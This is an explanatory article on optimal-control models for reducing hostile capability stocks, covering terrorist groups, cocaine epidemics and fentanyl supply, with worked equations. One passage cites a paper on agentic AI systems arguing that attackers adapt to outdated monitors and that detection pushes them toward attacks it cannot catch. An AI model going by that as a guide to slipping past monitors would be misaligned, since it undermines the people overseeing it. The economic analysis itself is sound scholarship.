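# Interdiction and prevention against adversaries who accumulate dual-use capabilities

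## How a hostile capability is modelled as a stock

Dual-use capabilities are goods, skills and technologies that serve both civilian and hostile purposes, such as fertiliser that can also make explosives, centrifuge parts, advanced computer chips and the training of engineers. An armed group or a hostile state usually builds them up over years and loses some as equipment wears out and people leave. A government can limit the danger by taking away what the adversary holds, stopping more from arriving, or making the capability less harmful, but its budget is limited. To study that choice, economists and operations researchers have borrowed models for controlling pollution, which also accumulates and fades, and applied them to illegal drugs, terrorism and nuclear weapons programmes.

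If a militant group trains ten new bomb-makers a year and loses a tenth of its existing ones because they quit, die or lose contact, then without interference it grows until it has a hundred, when yearly losses equal the ten new members. The police can arrest members, community programmes can keep recruits from joining, and the owners of likely targets can protect them. An arrest immediately removes a trained member, while a recruit who never joins might have stayed for only a few years anyway. The government has to decide how much to spend on each measure, and whether the split that suits a group of a hundred also suits a group of ten.

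### Stock, inflow and two kinds of loss

The stock is the capability an adversary holds at a given moment. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) lists a terrorist organisation's stock as including supporters, money, weapons, destructive know-how, a communications network, trained personnel, recruits willing to risk prison or death, and the tacit approval or active encouragement of states. Several of these have no natural unit, and Keohane and Zeckhauser acknowledge that such capabilities are "not neatly tallied" in dollars or operatives. They treat the stock as an accumulated potential to plan and carry out attacks. Any single figure for it is therefore an index, and a policy that works only at one exact value of the index is suspect.

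Inflow is the rate at which new capability reaches the adversary. The decay rate is the share of the stock lost per year without any government action. *Optimal Control of Counter-Terrorism Tactics* (Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 5 per cent a year for a terrorist organisation, to cover people who leave for reasons unconnected with the authorities. A written bomb recipe hardly decays. Keohane and Zeckhauser's model has no proportional decay, so an unopposed stock drifts upward at a constant average rate, with random rises and falls around it, and has no ceiling. The choice between these assumptions matters because losses that are a fixed share of the stock grow with it until they match the inflow, and the stock then stops growing.

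Obsolescence reduces a capability's value relative to newer ones, but not what it can do. A five-year-old computer chip still performs as many calculations per second as it did when new. It becomes less valuable each year to an adversary racing a rival with the latest equipment, but stays just as useful for a task with a fixed requirement, such as a simulation that needs a given number of calculations. If a modeller treats obsolescence as decay, the modelled stock shrinks even though the adversary still has the same working machines.

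### Interdiction, prevention and hardening

Government measures fall into three classes. Interdiction is enforcement against the adversary's holdings, deliveries or projects, including seizures, arrests, strikes and sabotage. Prevention stops capability from being sought or becoming available in the first place. Hardening reduces the harm a given capability can do, for instance through software patches or better-prepared emergency services.

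Keohane and Zeckhauser instead use four categories: stock control, flow control, "averting actions" that lower an attack's chance of success (such as X-raying baggage), and "amelioration" that limits the damage afterwards (such as vaccinating health workers against smallpox). Averting actions and amelioration are both hardening as defined here, since neither changes what the adversary holds. Their flow control combines prevention with interdiction. It includes education and economic development, which may reduce support for radical groups, as well as Israel's seizure in January 2002 of the *Karine A*, a ship carrying weapons.

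The word "prevention" causes the most trouble because it has at least three meanings in this literature. In drug policy it means persuading people not to start. *Optimal Control of Drug Epidemics* (Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues, 2000) weighs spending on this kind of prevention against spending on treatment for people who already use cocaine. In counter-terrorism the nearest equivalent is anything that cuts inflow, including intercepting money and arms. Research on computer security uses the word in a third sense. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists on AI systems that act on their own, uses it to mean removing whatever an attacker could exploit, for example by revoking a credential or deleting a destructive tool.

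What Nagaraj and Lee call prevention is called hardening in this report, and their argument for it depends on that meaning. They argue that monitors become outdated as attackers change their methods, so the defender must keep updating them, whereas a deleted tool stays deleted however capable the attacker later becomes. They do not claim the same permanence for a defence that only weakens the dangerous function, which must be rebuilt as fast as the adversary improves. Their argument does not apply to a campaign that discourages recruits, because such a campaign must persuade a new set of young people every year.

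### The basic equation

One line is enough to hold the main quantities:

dS/dt = a − p − (d + e)S

Here S is the stock and dS/dt its rate of change. The inflow without government action is a, and p is the part of that inflow that the government stops. The decay rate is d, and e is the share of the stock that enforcement removes each year. A measure's place in the equation depends on where it acts, whatever its name. Arresting a trained member raises e. Seizing a shipment is also interdiction, but it counts towards p because the weapons never reach the stock. Below, "prevention" refers to p and "removal" to e.

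The government's aim is to make total cost as low as possible:

total cost = ∫ exp(−rt) [hS + (cp/2)p² + (ce/2)e²] dt, from now into the indefinite future.

Each unit of stock does harm h per year. The discount rate r is how much less a cost counts for each year it is delayed. The constants cp and ce set how expensive prevention and removal are. Control costs are quadratic, so doubling either effort quadruples its cost. Keohane and Zeckhauser reason that prevention costs have this shape because intercepting a few large shipments is cheap compared with making sure that nothing gets through, and wavering recruits are easier to dissuade than committed ones. Bayón and colleagues also use linear harm and quadratic control costs.

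Hardening has no term of its own in the equation for the stock. It enters through h.

### What one more unit costs

Choosing a policy is difficult because today's decision changes the stock in every later year. Optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a policy's path over time to minimise total discounted cost, handles this by assigning the stock a shadow price, L. This is the total future cost, discounted to today, of one more unit in the adversary's hands. Once L is known, the government can choose its policy at each moment by comparing costs at that moment.

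The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students established the rule in the 1950s. Pontryagin's principle holds that along the best path the government must at every moment choose p and e to minimise

H = hS + (cp/2)p² + (ce/2)e² + L[a − p − (d + e)S],

which is the present cost plus the value of the change in the stock. A little more prevention adds cp × p to the bill per unit stopped and saves L. The government should therefore expand prevention until the two are equal:

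p = L/cp.

A little more removal adds ce × e to the bill, and it saves L on each unit it takes away. Since removal works on a share of the stock, the saving is L times S, and

e = LS/ce.

The shadow price has its own equation, dL/dt = (r + d + e)L − h. At a steady state, a level at which the stock stays constant because inflow equals losses, L is constant as well, and the equation gives

L = h/(r + d + e).

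The same formula follows from adding up the harm one unit does over time. A unit that arrives today does harm at rate h for as long as the adversary keeps it. The chance that the adversary still has it falls at rate d + e because of decay and enforcement, and future harm is discounted at rate r, so the total is h/(r + d + e). If newer equipment also makes the unit less harmful by a share o each year, and the removal rate stays fixed, the total becomes h/(r + d + e + o). The o term applies only if harm depends on relative capability, and it is never part of the equation for the stock.

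The calculation is harder away from the steady state because the government knows today's stock, but today's shadow price depends on everything that happens later. Bayón and colleagues use a standard remedy called the shooting method. They guess the starting price, run the equations forward, and correct the guess until the path meets the required end condition.

### A worked example

The following numbers are this reference's own illustration and describe no real group. Let one unit of stock be ten trained bomb-makers, so the group in the opening example has a = 1 and d = 0.10. Set h = 1, r = 0.05, cp = 20 and ce = 160.

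At the steady state, the government removes a tenth of the group each year (e = 0.10) and stops a fifth of the inflow (p = 0.20). The shadow price is 1/(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 4, which agrees with p = 4/20 = 0.20. The stock is (1 − 0.20)/(0.10 + 0.10) = 4, which agrees with e = (4 × 4)/160 = 0.10. A stock of 4 represents forty bomb-makers, compared with a hundred without intervention. Each year, the government stops two of the ten people who would have joined. The eight who do join replace four members lost to ordinary departures and four lost to arrest. Harm is 4 a year, prevention costs 0.4 and enforcement costs 0.8, for a total of 5.2, compared with 10 if the government does nothing.

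Changing only the decay rate gives the following steady states.

| Decay rate d | Stock without controls | Removal e | Prevention p | Shadow price L | Stock S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows without limit | 0.152 | 0.247 | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.041 | 0.128 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

The last two columns match only because cp happens to equal 1/r in this example. This makes the table easy to check, since every row must satisfy L³/160 + (0.05 + d)L = 1.

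Slow decay raises the value of stopping a unit, because a unit that gets through stays dangerous for longer. The table understates this effect. If the government could not remove units, L would be 20 with no decay, 6.67 with 10 per cent decay and 2.86 with 30 per cent, a sevenfold range. When the government removes units at the best rate, the range is less than twofold, because enforcement removes units that slow decay would leave in place. Long-lived capabilities are therefore the strongest case for early prevention chiefly when nobody can remove them afterwards.

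For the same reason, removal lowers the value of prevention. At a decay rate of 10 per cent, a government that can arrest members stops a fifth of the inflow, while one that could not arrest anyone would stop a third. Prevention also lowers the value of removal, though by less. Without prevention, the best removal rate would be about 0.112 instead of 0.10. Two agencies that each plan as if the other did not exist will therefore spend too much in total.

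The size of the stock also shifts the balance between prevention and enforcement. The rule e = LS/ce includes S because a campaign that catches one member in ten removes ten people from a group of a hundred but one from a group of ten. On the best path in the 10 per cent case, away from the steady state, a government facing a stock of 1 should stop about 0.23 of inflow and remove about 3 per cent of the group a year. With a stock of 10, it should stop about 0.17 of inflow and remove about 21 per cent of the group. Prevention falls as the stock grows because each new arrival joins a group that enforcement is already shrinking quickly.

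This last result depends on two assumptions that other authors reject. The first is that the cost of removal depends only on the share of the stock removed, so arresting a tenth of a large group costs no more than arresting a tenth of a small one. Bayón and colleagues assume nearly the opposite for intelligence-led arrests, because only a limited number of units can carry them out. With their figures, the same effort yields only about 26 per cent more arrests when the organisation is ten times as large. The second assumption is that each unit of the stock does the same harm. Keohane and Zeckhauser think that harm rises faster than the stock. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which did vastly more damage than the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa, although Al Qaeda's resources had grown far less in between. If they are right, an extra unit does more harm in a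 large stock, and prevention may need to grow with the stock, at least for a while.

Suppose hardening buildings halves h, the harm per unit, to 0.5, while decay stays at 10 per cent. The other two measures are then worth less, so the government relaxes them. As e falls to about 0.072 and p to about 0.112, the stock rises from 4 to about 5.15. Yearly harm drops from 4 to about 2.6, rather than to 2, because the stock has grown. Total yearly cost, excluding the cost of the hardening, falls from 5.2 to about 3.1. A sensible policy can therefore result in a larger hostile group, so the size of the stock is a poor measure of success by itself.

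### Steady states and tipping thresholds

With these numbers the example has only one steady state, so a stock that starts at 1 and a stock that starts at 10 should both end at 4. Many models of drugs and terrorism behave differently because they drop the constant inflow. Behrens and colleagues make the rate at which people start using cocaine depend on how many already use it. In the model of Bayón and colleagues, existing members do nearly all of the recruiting. A large stock then helps to replenish itself. It can also be too large for an enforcement agency of limited size, which could have overwhelmed a small stock.

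In such models, a government may be able either to spend heavily for a short time to bring the stock close to zero, or to contain it at a higher level and accept the remaining harm indefinitely. Both plans can satisfy Pontryagin's conditions, which are necessary for a best path but do not guarantee one in problems of this kind. The analyst therefore has to compare the combined total of spending and harm under each plan.

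Which plan is cheaper usually depends on the starting stock. Suppose that near-eradication costs 20 from a stock of 1 and 120 from a stock of 6, while containment costs 60 and 90, and that both costs rise linearly in between. Eradication is then cheaper from stocks below about 3.9, and containment is cheaper from larger ones. The stock at which the two costs are equal is the tipping threshold, also called a Skiba or DNSS point after the economists who analysed such points. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Treatment and Enforcement in Illicit Drug Control* (Tragler, Caulkins and Feichtinger, 2001) finds the same division in drug policy. If current users draw in new ones and control begins early, the government should use very large amounts of enforcement and treatment to cut the epidemic short. Otherwise it should only moderate the growth.

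A tipping threshold depends partly on the government's enforcement costs and its estimate of the harm each unit does. Cheaper enforcement or a higher estimate of harm will normally make eradication worthwhile from a larger stock. Two officials who agree on every fact about an adversary can therefore still recommend opposite policies because they value the harm differently. Delay is especially damaging near the threshold, because once the stock grows past it, only containment is worthwhile.

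### What the simple model leaves out

The costs in the example rise smoothly from zero, but military operations often have large fixed costs. A government facing these does better to wait until the stock reaches a trigger level, at which a large, costly reduction becomes worthwhile. The example also assumes that removing members creates no new ones. Bayón and colleagues add a term for provoked recruitment, the new inflow caused by enforcement itself. Using the rule e = LS/ce also requires knowing S, but a security service usually sees only attacks and arrests and has to infer the stock from them.

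A single number for the stock also leaves out its composition. Weapons may be worth little without trained people, and the adversary can spend money on either. Removing the scarcest ingredient does more than the average shadow price would suggest if the adversary needs every ingredient, and less if another ingredient can replace it.

The equation's hardest omission to repair is the adversary's ability to adapt. It treats a, d and h as constants, as a model of a polluted lake would, but Keohane and Zeckhauser themselves note that terrorists are strategic opponents. A country that vaccinates its population against smallpox may raise the chance of an anthrax attack, and one that tightens its borders may send the attackers to a neighbour. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar effect for computer networks, where better detection pushes an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards attacks that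 the detection cannot catch. Against opponents like these, the inflow and the harm per unit depend on the policy. A government that estimates both before it acts, and then treats them as fixed, will tend to expect too much from whichever measure the adversary can most easily get around.

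## Cocaine in the United States: when to enforce, prevent and treat

In drug-control models, the stock is people who use or sell a drug. They are not building weapons, and users have no common plan to defeat the government. Drug control was nevertheless the first field in which researchers worked out in detail how a policy mix should change over time, mainly because it had the data. A national household survey counted cocaine users in the United States, other official sources gave prices and budgets, and analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, had estimated in the early 1990s what each kind of programme achieved per dollar.

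RAND's *Enforcement or Treatment?* (Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham, 1996) compared treatment of heavy cocaine users with domestic enforcement, border interdiction and control in the source countries, and found treatment by far the most cost-effective. Its estimates described a single moment, so the ranking does not show what a government should do about a new drug that has few heavy users to treat. Behrens and Tragler (2001), in a review of later models, point out that RAND's projections also fixed the number of future new users in advance. In those projections, therefore, a user quitting could not reduce the number of people who started later.

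### Light users recruit and heavy users deter

To model how existing users affect recruitment, Behrens and colleagues separate light users, who have taken cocaine in the past year but less than weekly, from heavy users, who take it at least weekly and consume about seven times as much. Everyone starts as a light user, and some go on to heavy use. Light users bring in friends and siblings, and a few people start on their own. Heavy users recruit nobody, because they are visibly suffering or too old to mix with teenagers, and they slow recruitment by damaging the drug's reputation. This deterrent effect depends on the ratio of heavy to light users, so a thousand heavy users have a noticeable effect when there are two thousand light users but hardly any when there are a hundred thousand.

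The researchers tried about 60 formulas for this inflow against data from 1970 to 1991 and chose one of the five that fitted best. The model matches American cocaine use fairly closely, although actual light use peaked higher and more sharply than in the model.

In the model, prevention cuts the number of new users by some percentage, and treatment raises the rate at which heavy users quit. Early in an epidemic, most users are light users who readily recruit others, so preventing one person from starting also prevents those they would have recruited. Later, heavy users account for much of the consumption and their example already discourages others from starting, so prevention achieves less and treatment achieves more. The government should spend heavily on both for only a short period.

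Taken literally, the solution is for the government to stop prevention while the epidemic is still young and hold back treatment until it has matured. Treatment is delayed because heavy users in the model deter others only while they are still using, so curing them removes the warning and can raise consumption in the long run. Behrens and Tragler describe a later version in which people remember former heavy users. In that version, treatment is no longer counterproductive as long as society keeps remembering them, and prevention is worth funding throughout the epidemic. The switch from prevention to treatment therefore depends heavily on the doubtful assumption that heavy users stop deterring others once they quit.

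### Late starts and tied budgets

Behrens and colleagues solved their model under three budget rules. The most rigid ties total spending to cocaine consumption and permanently fixes the shares for prevention and treatment. A looser rule keeps the tied total but lets the shares change, and the loosest lets the government spend any amount at any time. Even the most rigid rule does better than no control. But a tied budget is smallest at the onset, when very large spending on prevention would do the most good. According to this model, people who believe that drug use does more harm should also give prevention a larger share.

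If the starting point is the conditions of 1970, the total of social harm and control spending rises steeply the longer the government waits to act. A late start misses the years when prevention works best, and some of the additional people who start using cocaine in those years become heavy users, who cost far more than light users.

### Enforcement as a tax

*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Treatment and Enforcement in Illicit Drug Control*, a 2001 paper by Tragler, Caulkins and Feichtinger, drops the distinction between light and heavy users and adds police enforcement. They expect enforcement to work like a tax, raising the price because sellers want compensation for the added risk. They do not expect arrests to shrink the market by taking sellers off the street, because other sellers easily replace them.

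Wetter (2016), in *Prevention, Treatment, and Law Enforcement in a One-State Optimal Control Model*, sets out the equations of a successor model by two of the same researchers. Without its prevention term, the stock of users changes as follows:

dS/dt = kS^0.3 × P^−0.25 − mP^0.25 × S − c(u/S)^0.6 × S

S is the number of users, P the price of a pure gram and u yearly spending on treatment, while k, m and c are constants. The three terms are new users, users who quit unaided and users who quit because of treatment. Enforcement spending, v, enters through the price:

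P = P₀ + g(v/S),

where P₀ is the price with minimal enforcement, about $68, and g is a constant. Doubling the price cuts the number of new users by 16 per cent, raises unaided quitting by 19 per cent and lowers each remaining user's consumption by 29 per cent. Enforcement against sellers therefore acts on inflow, losses and harm per unit at the same time.

The numbers come from the American cocaine epidemic. INFORMS's *Drug War Strategy* (2001), a news release from the society that published the 2001 paper, gives about 6.5 million users in 1992 and 1993, a price of about $110 per pure gram, and an average of about 1 million new users a year between 1972 and 1992. One treatment admission cost $1,700 to $2,000 and had a 13 per cent chance of ending heavy use, or roughly $13,000 to $15,000 per success.

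The shadow price formula gives a rough check on whether that is good value. Health and productivity losses of about $20 billion a year come to about $3,000 per user. About 11 per cent of users quit unaided each year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent, so one more user costs society about $20,000 in total, not counting anyone that user recruits. Even on this narrow count, the average success is worth its price, though each further success costs more as spending per user rises.

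Since cocaine's price depends on enforcement per user, a given police budget achieves less as the market grows. Holding the price at its 1992 level costs about $9.5 billion a year with 6.5 million users, but only $950 million with 650,000. The number of users also grows proportionally much faster when it is small. With 650,000 users and the same price, the equation gives about 500,000 new users a year, while 70,000 quit unaided. With 6.5 million users, it gives 1 million new users a year, while 700,000 quit unaided. Preventing people from starting therefore matters most early on, and helping users quit becomes more important as their number grows.

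When a government can only moderate an epidemic's growth, Tragler and colleagues recommend spending mainly on enforcement at first. Enforcement spending then rises, but treatment spending rises much faster, and enforcement's share falls further once fewer people start using the drug. INFORMS adds that a reasonably stringent regime must remain in place. Behrens and colleagues gave the early role to prevention, but their model contains no enforcement and Tragler's 2001 model contains no prevention. Both papers support acting early in an epidemic to keep people from starting to use the drug, but neither shows whether enforcement or prevention does this better.

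### Eradicating early or accommodating

In the successor model, the choice between eradication and accommodation (also called managed growth) depends on the current number of users. If each gram of cocaine does $100 of social harm, the tipping threshold is 334,339 users. Below it, the government should drive use down to 10,000 people, a floor that allows for users who can't be found. Above it, the best plan leads to about 3.24 million users, compared with 14.9 million if the government does nothing. The threshold is sensitive to the floor, so its six digits don't indicate accuracy. Wetter reports that raising the floor to 20,000 users lowers the threshold to 128,268.

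Eradication on these terms requires very early detection. In 1970, 334,000 users would have been about one American in 600, so a survey of 6,000 people would have found around ten. Officials would also have had little time to confirm the finding, because under the equation an uncontrolled epidemic grows from 10,000 users to the threshold in about a year. Caulkins (2000), in *Measurement and Analysis of Drug Problems and Drug Control Efforts*, listed the emergence and early control of epidemics among the subjects that needed better information.

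Data can have large gaps even for a well-established epidemic. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Prevention and Treatment*, Großlicht (2003) fitted a similar model to Australian heroin use. Großlicht had data on the total budget but not on how it was split between prevention and treatment. Großlicht also had to assume that treatment accounted for half of all quitting, and borrowed several parameters from the American cocaine models.

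The money would also be hard to obtain. The 1992 figures imply enforcement spending of about $1,460 per user a year, and a budget tied to that rate would provide $146 million against an epidemic of 100,000 users. Eradication needs far more per user than accommodation does. Behrens and Tragler expect the public to reject such sums for a problem it can hardly see. INFORMS notes that officials who succeeded might never get credit, since no one would see the epidemic they had averted.

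Even a government with enough information and money needs to know how much harm a gram of cocaine does. Health and productivity losses alone come to $67.60 per gram, and the modellers used $100 to allow for crime. If the harm is below about $70 per gram, the threshold disappears and accommodation is better than eradication from any starting stock. Whether the government should ever attempt eradication can therefore depend on whether it counts the costs of crime.

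The advice is just as sensitive to how fast a small epidemic grows. Wetter replaced the recruitment formula with a logistic curve, in which recruitment slows as the number of users nears a maximum of about 22 million. The two formulas give almost the same inflow at 6.5 million users, but small epidemics grow much more slowly on the logistic curve. Without controls, growth from 10,000 users to 334,000 takes about 24 years instead of one. With this curve and an assumed harm of $100 a gram, near-eradication is the best plan from every starting number of users. Wetter obtained a threshold, at about 6.9 million users, only after cutting the assumed harm to $34 a gram.

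The faster curve fits the history of cocaine better. On the slower, logistic curve, an uncontrolled epidemic takes about 50 years to grow from 10,000 users to 6.5 million, which seems too slow given that Rydell and colleagues date the start of the American epidemic to the late 1960s. But a new drug may spread differently, and a government would have to choose between eradication and accommodation before it had enough data to know how the drug would spread.

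### Crackdowns and the number of dealers

The models above reduce the whole supply side to a price. Kort, Feichtinger and colleagues (1996), in *Optimal Enforcement Policies (Crackdowns) on a Drug Market*, look at the sellers themselves during a crackdown, an intensive police campaign in one area. Dealers enter the market when dealing pays better than their other options and leave when it pays worse:

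dN/dt = s[R/N − (E/N)^γ − w]

N is the number of dealers, R their combined profit before the crackdown's costs, E the enforcement effort, w what a dealer could earn elsewhere, and s the speed at which dealers respond. The dealers share the police pressure equally. Kort and colleagues assume dealers like risk, so γ is below 1 and the burden on a dealer less than doubles when the pressure on him doubles. The government minimises the discounted total of enforcement costs and harm, with harm proportional to the number of dealers.

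The best policy depends on where the customers come from. In a buyers' market, total sales are fixed and dealers compete for shares. If the police drive out half the dealers, the rest each earn twice as much. Enforcement pressure on each remaining dealer also doubles, but the burden it imposes grows only as the square root of the pressure (γ = 0.5), so it rises by 41 per cent. Dealing therefore becomes more attractive as the market shrinks. Clearing the market completely would take an enormous effort, so the police do better to use enforcement to hold the number of dealers constant, well above zero.

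In a sellers' market, every dealer brings new customers, so when one leaves, the others earn no more. But each of them then gets more police attention, so some of them leave too. Sustained enforcement can therefore make a small market collapse. In a very large market, extra enforcement puts so little pressure on each dealer that it is best not to add any. Between these extremes, the police should close the smaller markets and hold the larger ones at a constant size.

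The result for the buyers' market depends heavily on how willing dealers are to take risks. In an earlier model, which mainly assumed cautious dealers, such a market could collapse under a finite amount of enforcement. Another earlier analysis recommended maximum enforcement until the market was gone, but it treated elimination as a requirement and set an artificial ceiling on enforcement. Kort and colleagues think harm actually rises more than proportionally with market size, which would strengthen the case for shrinking a large market.

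### Whether tougher enforcement raises prices

The tax analogy works only if more enforcement raises drug prices, and the evidence for that is weak. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) estimate that an American dealer's risk of incarceration rose at least fivefold. Yet illegal drug prices have generally fallen since 1990. Prices might have fallen further with fewer arrests, so the decline does not rule out an effect of enforcement.

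Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, distinguish the effect of prohibition from the effect of enforcing it harder. Prohibition itself keeps prices far above what they would be in a legal market. But Pollack and Reuter find little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices even at the level of the trade that the police target, let alone on the street. The studies are few and have serious methodological problems, so they could have missed a modest effect.

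This directly challenges the cocaine models, in which enforcement raises the price from $68 to $107 a gram. If most of that $39 increase comes from prohibition itself, an established epidemic calls for less enforcement and more treatment than the models imply. The case for early eradication is harder to judge, because experience with large, established markets is a poor guide to the effects of very heavy enforcement against a tiny one.

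Enforcement can also harm the countries where drugs originate. In *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, Felbab-Brown (2014) connects the finding on prices with her research on drug crops, which found that destroying them often strengthens the bonds between insurgents and local people and fails to bankrupt militant groups.

The recent fall in fentanyl deaths suggests that supply can still matter. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate of fentanyl deaths had dropped by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) attributes much of the decline to a major supply disruption, based on American and Canadian government data and discussions on Reddit. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the likely cause was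 tighter Chinese control of the chemicals traffickers use to make the drug.

That explanation remains in dispute. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points to other explanations, including the work of the harm reduction movement and the earlier deaths of many of those at highest risk. Even if the supply explanation is right, it supports controls on an ingredient that traffickers cannot easily replace, and gives little support to the claim that arresting more dealers raises the price.

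## Al Qaeda: steady pressure on inflow and occasional strikes on the stock

In the cocaine models, the cost of enforcement rises smoothly because police can make a few more or a few fewer arrests each month, but a military invasion can't be adjusted in such small steps. Keohane and Zeckhauser, writing after the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, built their model of Al Qaeda around the large fixed cost of such operations. Under that assumption, the government should keep pressure on inflow most of the time but strike the stock only when it has grown large enough to justify the expense.

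The mathematics came from environmental economics. In *Controlling Stocks and Flows to Promote Quality*, Keohane, Van Roy and Zeckhauser (2000) had studied how to combine slowing the decline of something valuable with occasionally restoring it, with examples ranging from atomic waste to zebra mussels.

### Capacity, harm and the four tools

Because attacks are rare and vary greatly in scale, Keohane and Zeckhauser measure the harm from a stock of terror capacity, S, as the certain loss, L(S), that society would consider as bad as the uncertain attacks the stock might produce. They assume that L(S) rises faster than S. To support this, they compare the attacks of 1998 and 2001 and argue that a biological attack could do ten times the damage of September 11 with a much smaller increase in capacity. They acknowledge that public anxiety may behave differently, since a 5 per cent chance of a radioactive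 bomb in Manhattan might worry people almost as much as a 25 per cent chance.

The formal model covers only two of the four tools, stock control and flow control, which both change the stock. Stock control includes invading Afghanistan, destroying explosives laboratories in the West Bank and killing terrorist leaders. Flow control includes exposing charities that finance terrorism, putting pressure on states that sponsor it and broadcasting to potential supporters. The other two tools, averting attacks and limiting their damage, would lower L(S) instead.

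Between strikes, the stock changes as follows:

dS = (m − q)dt + s dw

Here dS is the change in the stock over a short time dt. The drift, m, is the stock's average growth if the government does nothing, and q is the part of that growth that flow control stops, like p in the basic equation. The last term adds random changes from events such as a key member's capture or escape, or a shift in public opinion. In that term, w follows Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, and s sets the size of its swings.

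As in the basic equation, each further unit of flow control costs more than the last, but a strike costs a fixed amount C however large the stock is. Once an army has moved its troops and built its bases, searching one more camp adds little to the cost. Keohane and Zeckhauser suggest that a dozen bombing runs may cost half as much as several hundred. They see the same pattern in diplomacy, where Israel drew broadly similar condemnation whether it killed one militant leader or sent tanks into a city.

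### Why the government waits

The government lets the hostile stock rise to a trigger level and then cuts it to a much lower one. Economists worked out the mathematics of the reverse problem in the 1950s, in which a shop that pays the same delivery charge for any size of order lets its shelves run down to a set level and then refills them. A strike also has a fixed cost, so the government pays the full amount to remove very little if it strikes too early, but the harm mounts if it waits too long. The strike need not aim for zero, because the last remnants of an organisation may be prohibitively expensive to remove.

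*Managing the quality of a resource with stock and flow controls* (Keohane, Van Roy and Zeckhauser, 2007), a fuller treatment of the theory, concludes that a government that finds the stock already past the trigger level should act immediately. In the cocaine models, by contrast, a government that discovers a large epidemic, already past the tipping threshold, should settle for containing it. The advice differs because treating ten times as many cocaine users costs far more, whereas a strike with a purely fixed cost is better value against a larger target.

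The prospect of a strike also changes the value of flow control. The shadow price of one more unit is the extra harm it will do before the next strike, discounted to today. This price is low when the stock is small, because most of that harm lies far in the future, and rises as the stock grows and the period of severe harm comes closer. It falls again as the stock nears the level that triggers a strike, because the strike will soon remove the unit anyway. Keohane and colleagues compare this to maintaining the Longfellow Bridge between Boston and Cambridge, since there is no need to fill cracks in a bridge that is about to be replaced.

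They prove that flow control has a single peak and falls to zero at the trigger if the strike's cost is entirely fixed. If striking a larger stock costs more, some flow control remains worthwhile up to the trigger. If that extra cost is high enough, the government should never strike.

### A simulated campaign

Keohane and Zeckhauser solve the model numerically for one set of figures. If a period is a week, the stock grows by an average of 1.5 units a week, or 78 a year. Chance typically shifts the year's growth by about 22 units in either direction. A strike costs 13,000 and cuts the stock to 250, which the group would take a little over three years to accumulate from nothing. Stopping q units of inflow a week costs 40q², so stopping half a unit costs 10 and stopping a full unit costs 40. Weekly harm is exp(0.05(S − 400)), where S is the stock, so it is 1 at a stock of 400 and 148 at a stock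 of 500.

The trigger for a strike is a stock of about 500. Postponing the strike by a week saves about 65, because the discount rate is 0.5 per cent a week and the delay also postpones every later cost. At a stock of 450, harm is only 12 a week, so waiting is better. By 500, a week's harm exceeds the saving from delay.

After a strike, flow control rises with the stock, peaks below the full inflow of 1.5 units a week, and then falls as the stock approaches 500. Its average level follows from the cost of the strike. At the trigger, the government is indifferent between keeping a stock of 500 and paying 13,000 to reduce it to 250. The shadow prices of the 250 units in between must therefore add up to 13,000, or 52 each on average. The marginal cost of stopping q units is 80q, so flow control averages 52/80, or 0.65 units a week, across that range of stocks, which is less than half the inflow.

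### Slow and fast growth

Keohane and Zeckhauser repeat the simulation with drifts of 1.0 and 3.0. To see roughly why faster growth favours strikes, suppose the government had to choose between stopping all growth and letting the stock climb from 250 to 500 before striking.

| Drift per week | Weeks from 250 to 500 | Average weekly cost of strikes alone | Weekly cost of stopping all growth |
|---|---|---|---|
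| 1.0 | 250 | 52 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 167 | 78 | 90 |
| 3.0 | 83 | 156 | 360 |

When the drift doubles, strikes become twice as frequent and cost twice as much per week, but stopping all growth costs four times as much. The two strategies cost the same at a drift of 1.3. This comparison leaves out harm, discounting and combining the tools, but its result is close to that of the full solution. With the same figures, Keohane and colleagues find that flow control can hold the stock steady on average only up to a drift of just above 1.2.

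So at a drift of 1.0, the stock stays near a steady level, and the government strikes only after an unusually large random rise. At 1.5, flow control slows the stock's growth but never stops it. At 3.0, the government relies almost entirely on periodic strikes. New units then do harm for a shorter time before the next strike, which further reduces the value of stopping them.

With fast growth, the stock is about equally likely to be anywhere between 250 and the trigger, so an official who sees it rising cannot conclude that the policy has failed. Keohane and Zeckhauser therefore reject holding terrorism at some "manageable" level when strikes have large economies of scale, and also reject the hope of ending it with one blow.

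### How strikes and flow control affect each other

Keohane and colleagues prove that the possibility of a strike, even a very rare one, lowers the best level of flow control at every stock below the trigger, unless flow control is already at its maximum. Flow control can raise or lower the trigger. It can postpone the need for a strike, but it can also justify an earlier one because it keeps the stock low for longer afterwards. In their simulations, the second effect outweighs the first when growth is fast enough.

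Similarly, a more patient government, one that gives more weight to the future, spends more on flow control while the stock is small. Once the stock is large, it spends less, because it will strike sooner.

Greater random variation is usually a reason to wait, since the stock may fall by itself, and if it doesn't, a later strike will cost no more. Keohane and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently patient government whose only tool is the strike does better when the stock fluctuates more, because it can strike to reverse a sharp rise and doesn't need to correct a sharp fall.

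These results assume that the government strikes when the stock reaches the trigger. If it relaxes flow control because it expects to strike, and then loses political support for the strike, the stock keeps growing when each additional unit does the most harm. Keeping some flow control is a sensible precaution in case the strike is delayed.

### Afghanistan before and after September 2001

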